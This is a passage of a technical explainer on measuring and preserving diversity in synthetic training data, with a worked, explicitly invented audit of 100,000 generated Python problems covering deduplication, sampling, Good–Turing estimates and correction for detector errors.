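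Real data rarely has a single centre, and real filters are seldom this strict. The proof still points to a risk in common practice, because many pipelines keep only the generated texts that most resemble a trusted collection. Qiao and colleagues propose that institutions combine their reference sets without exchanging raw records, which reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments. A developer with only one narrow reference set could use it to reject clear errors instead of ranking every text by similarity.

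### One source model or several

Using more than one generator can also limit shared errors. Schaffelder and Gatt took about 15,000 questions and instructions with human answers and had models write alternative answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on answers from Llama alone, from four models of similar size, or from people.

Researchers used perplexity to measure how predictable each fine-tuned model's output was to the original Llama. For the smaller model, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on Llama's answers, 1.38 after training on answers from four sources, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Models trained on four sources also predicted held-out human answers better than those trained on one.

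Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that drawing synthetic data from several sources can reduce the narrowing it causes. This is plausible, but the single source was always a Llama model, so the comparison changes both the number of sources and whether the data comes from outside the model's own family. Text from Qwen alone might have raised perplexity just as much, because it is less similar to what Llama generates. Adding a group trained on text from one outside model would separate the two explanations. The experiment also covers only one round of fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts over repeated rounds.

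In a ten-round test, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of data among different numbers of models, which then trained on their combined output. With only the original data, a single model did best because it had the most data to learn from. In later rounds, setups with one or two models deteriorated quickly, and four models had the lowest average perplexity over the ten rounds. In a 20-round extension, the best number of models kept rising.

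Splitting the data therefore hurts performance at first and helps only if the loop continues. The outcome was again perplexity, so the larger groups predicted text better after many rounds but did not necessarily write about a wider range of things.

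## Auditing a synthetic data set from start to finish

A developer has to combine these measures in one audit to catch a loss of diversity before training the next model. In this invented example, a developer has 100,000 Python programming problems with solutions, all written by one language model. The figures for this data set are also invented, and any figures from real studies appear with the study's name.

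The size of a synthetic data set can overstate its diversity. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA generated about 14 million Python problems from only 91 programming concepts. The generator received up to four concepts at a time and wrote up to five problems for each combination. There are 2,798,341 combinations of one to four concepts, and five problems for each would make 14.0 million. The total reflects the number of combinations, and two combinations can easily lead to the same problem.

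### Purpose and definition

The developer wants to train a small model to solve unfamiliar beginner and intermediate tasks. The main unit is therefore the task, and two solutions to the same task count once. Variety among solutions still matters for teaching, so the developer measures it separately. *C2|Q>* (2025), which describes a framework for quantum software, similarly analyses its synthetic programs at the levels of code, algorithm and problem instance.

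In this audit, two problems are duplicates if a correct solution to one solves the other after changing only names, story and input format. A written definition also has to settle borderline cases. The solutions to "add up the even numbers" and "add up the multiples of three" may differ by only one digit, but the problems count as different because their outputs differ.

Two people should label some pairs independently to test the definition. Sannini and colleagues began with a pilot of 30 pairs of Solidity functions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They still had to discuss 30 pairs, and 13 of those became non-clones once they agreed on a stricter view of extra features such as fees. In a sample of 385 pairs, that decision lowers the share of clones by about three percentage points.

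### Invalid solutions and surface copies

The developer first runs every solution against its tests. The developer also needs to check the tests, because a wrong test rejects correct programs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes validating generated tests with solutions already known to be correct. In the invented case, the solutions to 7,000 problems fail, leaving 93,000 problems.

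Hashing and MinHash, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.9, then remove 3,000 surface copies and leave 90,000 problems. The threshold is high because programming problems share a lot of stock wording, such as "Given a list of integers, return". *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that word overlap and embeddings both tended to match different problems that used the same template. Its deduplication step therefore removed a question only if its whole text appeared inside another, which still eliminated 7.5% of the code samples.

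When very short prompts produced many duplicates, NVIDIA also found it effective to have a model write a title of five to eight words for each problem and then deduplicate the titles. A title leaves out the story, but it also leaves out details that can change the task, so the developer in this audit uses matching titles to choose pairs to check and doesn't delete problems based on them.

### Drawing the sample

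To look for duplicates, the developer should sample individual problems and compare every pair in the sample, rather than draw separate random pairs. Suppose the nearest-neighbour estimator of Kazdan and colleagues gives an effective number of 44,800. If there are 44,800 equally common distinct problems, one random pair in 44,800 is a duplicate. Drawing 10,000 random pairs would yield an average of 0.2 duplicates, but 10,000 random problems form 49,995,000 pairs, about 1,100 of which are duplicates.

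Chance error falls quickly as the sample grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. A sample of 1,000 problems would contain about 11 duplicate pairs, with a typical chance error of 30%. With 10,000 problems, the error is 3%. The sample must come from the whole file at random. Developers often store generated data in the order of the prompts, so the first 10,000 problems might come from only a few prompts.

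### Labelling by similarity band

A random sample of 1,000 of the 50 million pairs would probably contain no duplicates, so the developer sorts the pairs into bands by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and labels some from each band.

| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Labelled | Duplicates among them | Estimated duplicates in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 600 | 100 | 80 | 480 |
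| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1,400 | 100 | 25 | 350 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 8,000 | 200 | 6 | 240 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 100,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.60 | 49,885,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Each band's estimate is the share of duplicates among its labelled pairs times the number of pairs in the band. The estimates add up to 1,070 duplicate pairs, which gives an effective number of 49,995,000/1,070, or about 46,700. Allowing for sampling error in the labels, the 95% range is roughly 39,000 to 59,000, which agrees with the nearest-neighbour estimate. The true range is somewhat wider because one problem can appear in many pairs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 0.70 to 0.80 band, where six labelled duplicates represent an estimated 240, so further labels would help most there.

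*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a smoother version of this design at Pinterest. A post with a high risk score is more likely to enter the sample, and its label gets correspondingly less weight in the estimate. The score affects only which posts get labels, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

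Without the weighting, a recall estimate can be far too high. Sannini and colleagues reported a recall of 97%, based on about 227 clones in a sample of their candidate pairs and seven in a sample of pairs their method had excluded. But the first sample represented 2.7 million pairs and the second 8.2 billion. Scaling up the counts gives about 1.6 million clones among the candidates and 149 million among the excluded pairs, for a recall of about 1%. Seven clones are too few for a precise figure, but a recall of 97% can't be right for the whole collection.

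The bottom rows of the table have the same problem. When none of 300 labelled pairs is a duplicate, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% limit is about three divided by the number of labels). Among pairs scoring below 0.60, that would mean nearly 500,000 duplicates. More random labels would hardly help, so the developer has the generator reword 200 problems. Of these rewordings, 196 score at least 0.70 against their originals. This suggests that the lower bands hold few duplicates, if the generator's accidental repeats resemble its deliberate rewordings.

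### Kinds that the sample missed

A sample can also miss whole types of problem, just as resampling can lose rare examples. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones.

The Good–Turing estimate measures this gap using the kinds that appear exactly once:

share of problems that belong to unseen kinds ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* is the sample size. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the formula while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The formula works because a problem whose kind appears only once in the sample would be new compared with the other 9,999. Exactly *f*₁ problems meet this condition, so *f*₁/*n* is a good estimate of the chance that the next problem will be of a new kind.

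Suppose a model labels each solution by technique and data structure, as one did for Jangra and Muresan, whose scheme has 64 techniques and 22 data structures. The sample contains 640 combinations, of which 150 appear once and 70 appear twice. The unseen share is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower limit for the number of unseen combinations, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. Here the limit is about 160, so the sample has missed at least a fifth of the combinations in the data set, though the missed ones account for very few problems.

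Both estimates depend on accurate labels. A labelling mistake often creates a combination that appears nowhere else, so the developer should check the 150 single cases by hand before trusting either figure.

Predicting how many new kinds a much larger data set would contain is harder. If the developer draws another *t* × *n* problems, the classical estimate of the number of new kinds is *f*₁*t* − *f*₂*t*² + *f*₃*t*³ and so on. At *t* = 8, *f*₃ is multiplied by 512, so small errors in the counts cause large errors in the estimate. *UCS* (2026) limits these errors by cutting off high counts, smoothing the rest and ruling out negative estimates. In this audit, labelling the other 80,000 problems would be safer than extrapolating to them.

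### Correcting for detector errors

The developer may want a program to judge all 110,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.60 or more, about 1% of which are true duplicates. One option is the MiniLM comparison of function summaries, which had a recall of 31% and a specificity (the share of non-duplicates left unflagged) of 84% in the Solidity study.

| | Duplicates | Different problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
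| Candidate pairs | 1,100 | 108,900 | 110,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 341 | 17,424 | 17,765 |

The detector flags 16% of the pairs, but only 2% of those flags are correct. A developer who treated every flag as correct would calculate an effective number of about 2,800 instead of 44,800.

If the two error rates are known, a formula can correct the total. The flagged share *p* consists of true duplicates that the detector finds and other pairs that it wrongly flags. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and true share θ,

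*p* = θ*r* + (1 − θ)(1 − *s*)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges. Here it gives 0.0015/0.15, or 1%, which is correct.

The 1% estimate is correct only because the example uses exact rates. The correction divides by 0.15, which multiplies any error in the flagged share by about 6.7. If the detector flagged 17.15% of pairs instead of 16.15%, the corrected estimate would rise from 1% to 7.7%. At 15.15%, it would be −5.7%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem with real data. When specificity was estimated from only three labels, three of four corrected rates fell below zero.

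Errors in the specificity distort the corrected share just as much. The 84% figure comes from about 158 non-clones, so its typical sampling error is 2.9 points. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, this alone produces an error of about 19 points in the corrected share. Reducing that 19-point error to a quarter of a point would take about 940,000 labelled non-duplicates.

A better detector is the only practical remedy. One with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity would flag about 1,100 pairs, 90% of them correctly. A one-point error in the flagged share would then move the estimate by only 1.1 points. Specificity matters most when duplicates are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items are true positives, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

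No formula can correct a detector that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that missed most faults in customer conversations, and it also applies when exact hashing finds no duplicates in a data set.

Borrowing error rates from another data set is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on new data if the judge's errors depend only on the true answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these errors can also depend on which model wrote the text. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, *r* + *s* − 1 was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler also found a case where using the same error rates for two models reversed the result of comparing them. A developer comparing two generators therefore needs labelled pairs from both.

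### Reading scores that disagree

The developer now computes several diversity scores on random samples of 2,000 problems and compares them with scores on samples of the same size from a reference set of 20,000 exercises written by teachers. One of the nine researchers who tried out the software by Su and colleagues complained that the documentation gave little help in deciding whether a difference between data sets was meaningful. Repeating the sampling is a useful first check, because a difference no larger than the variation between samples of one data set could easily be chance.

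The generated problems score higher than the teachers' exercises on distinct-2, and the two sets have about the same Vendi score for problem texts. For solutions, using an embedding trained to recognise algorithms, the Vendi score is 9 for the generated set and 21 for the teachers' set. Disagreements like this help locate the fault, and this one suggests that the generated set lacks variety in its algorithms rather than its wording.

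| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Varied wording, few behaviours | The generator rewords a small number of tasks, perhaps through personas | Run the solutions to similar problems on shared inputs and compare outputs |
| Many topics, one solution method | New stories around the same algorithm | Label the methods in 200 solutions, then prompt for different ones |
| Uniform wording, many behaviours | The model's house style | Hand-label pairs with high similarity, and compare style and meaning embeddings |
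| High mean distance, very close nearest neighbours | Tight clusters of copies that lie far apart | Read the largest clusters |
| Many kinds, low effective number | One template dominates | List the largest groups and the prompts that produced them |
| High diversity, many failed tests | Errors count as variety | Recompute the scores on valid examples only |
| High diversity, poor match to the reference set | The data covers the wrong subjects | Read the reference examples that are furthest from any generated one |

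The second row fits the invented case. The developer labels 200 of the model's solutions, and 140 are a single loop that updates a total or a dictionary. Some of these tasks may have no other sensible solution, so the developer also labels 200 of the teachers' solutions and finds only 80 of this kind. The topics are varied, but the model's solutions are less varied than the teachers'.

### Keep, thin or regenerate

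The effective number describes what the generator tends to produce, and a finite data set will miss some of that by chance. If 44,800 problems are equally common, 90,000 random draws will include about

44,800 × (1 − e^(−90,000/44,800)) = 38,800

of them, in 2.3 versions each on average. The range from the hand labels, 39,000 to 59,000, corresponds to about 35,000 to 46,000 distinct problems in the data set.

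Keeping all 90,000 examples is defensible, since two or three versions of a problem probably do little harm and may teach different solutions. Thinning the set saves training time and reduces the weight of common problems, but it can't add missing ones. Limiting each problem to three versions would remove about 9,900 examples without losing any distinct problem, as long as the developer groups the versions correctly.

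*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a pipeline that confirms each suspected duplicate before merging linked pairs, which helps keep a false match from joining two large groups.

Thinning by similarity alone is cruder. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cut 75,084 programming problems to 30,437 by keeping only one of any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The average similarity between a problem and its ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.792 to 0.698. Removing similar problems almost inevitably lowers this average, so the fall doesn't show that the deleted problems were duplicates. In the invented data, a cutoff of 0.9 would wrongly match 120 pairs in the sample and miss 590 of the estimated 1,070 duplicate pairs.

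Running the same generator again to get another 90,000 valid problems would add only about 5,200 new ones if all 44,800 distinct problems are equally common, so the developer has to change the prompts. One method in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* starts from a list of 1,000 algorithms and generates problems for them, and another combines the ideas of two existing problems. *InfoSynth* (2026) generates three variants at a time and keeps the two least similar to the existing data. This favours unusual problems, so it also needs a check that they are valid.

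The narrow range of solution methods can be widened without writing new problems. Jangra and Muresan found that one model with a suitable prompting strategy produced more variety than the pooled ordinary solutions of 24 models. They also cite a study of 11 tasks in which naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable way to control which algorithm a model used.

The developer keeps at most three versions of each problem, choosing versions with different methods where possible, and requests new solutions that use named algorithms. The developer then pools the new data with the old and runs the same audit again, so that repeats across the two batches count as duplicates.

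### What to report

Another developer can interpret the result only if the report includes the choices behind it. For the 90,000 problems before thinning, the entries would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Programming task; solution methods measured separately |
| Definition of sameness | One correct solution solves both tasks after changes to names, story and input format |
| Embedding | Model name and version, the text embedded and any length limit |
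| Sample size | 10,000 random problems from 90,000 for duplicates; 2,000 per sample for diversity scores |
| Thresholds | Jaccard 0.9 for surface copies; cosine bands from 0.60 to 0.90 for labelling |
| Error rates | Agreement between the two raters; recall and specificity of any detector, with the number of labels behind each |
| Reference set | 20,000 exercises by teachers, sampled in the same way |
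| Result and uncertainty | Effective number 44,800 from nearest neighbours and 46,700 from hand labels (95% range about 39,000 to 59,000); very few duplicates assumed below a cosine of 0.70 |

The developer should also publish the labelled pairs and the size of each band. Someone who considers "add up the even numbers" and "add up the multiples of three" to be the same task could then relabel the pairs and recalculate the total without repeating the audit.
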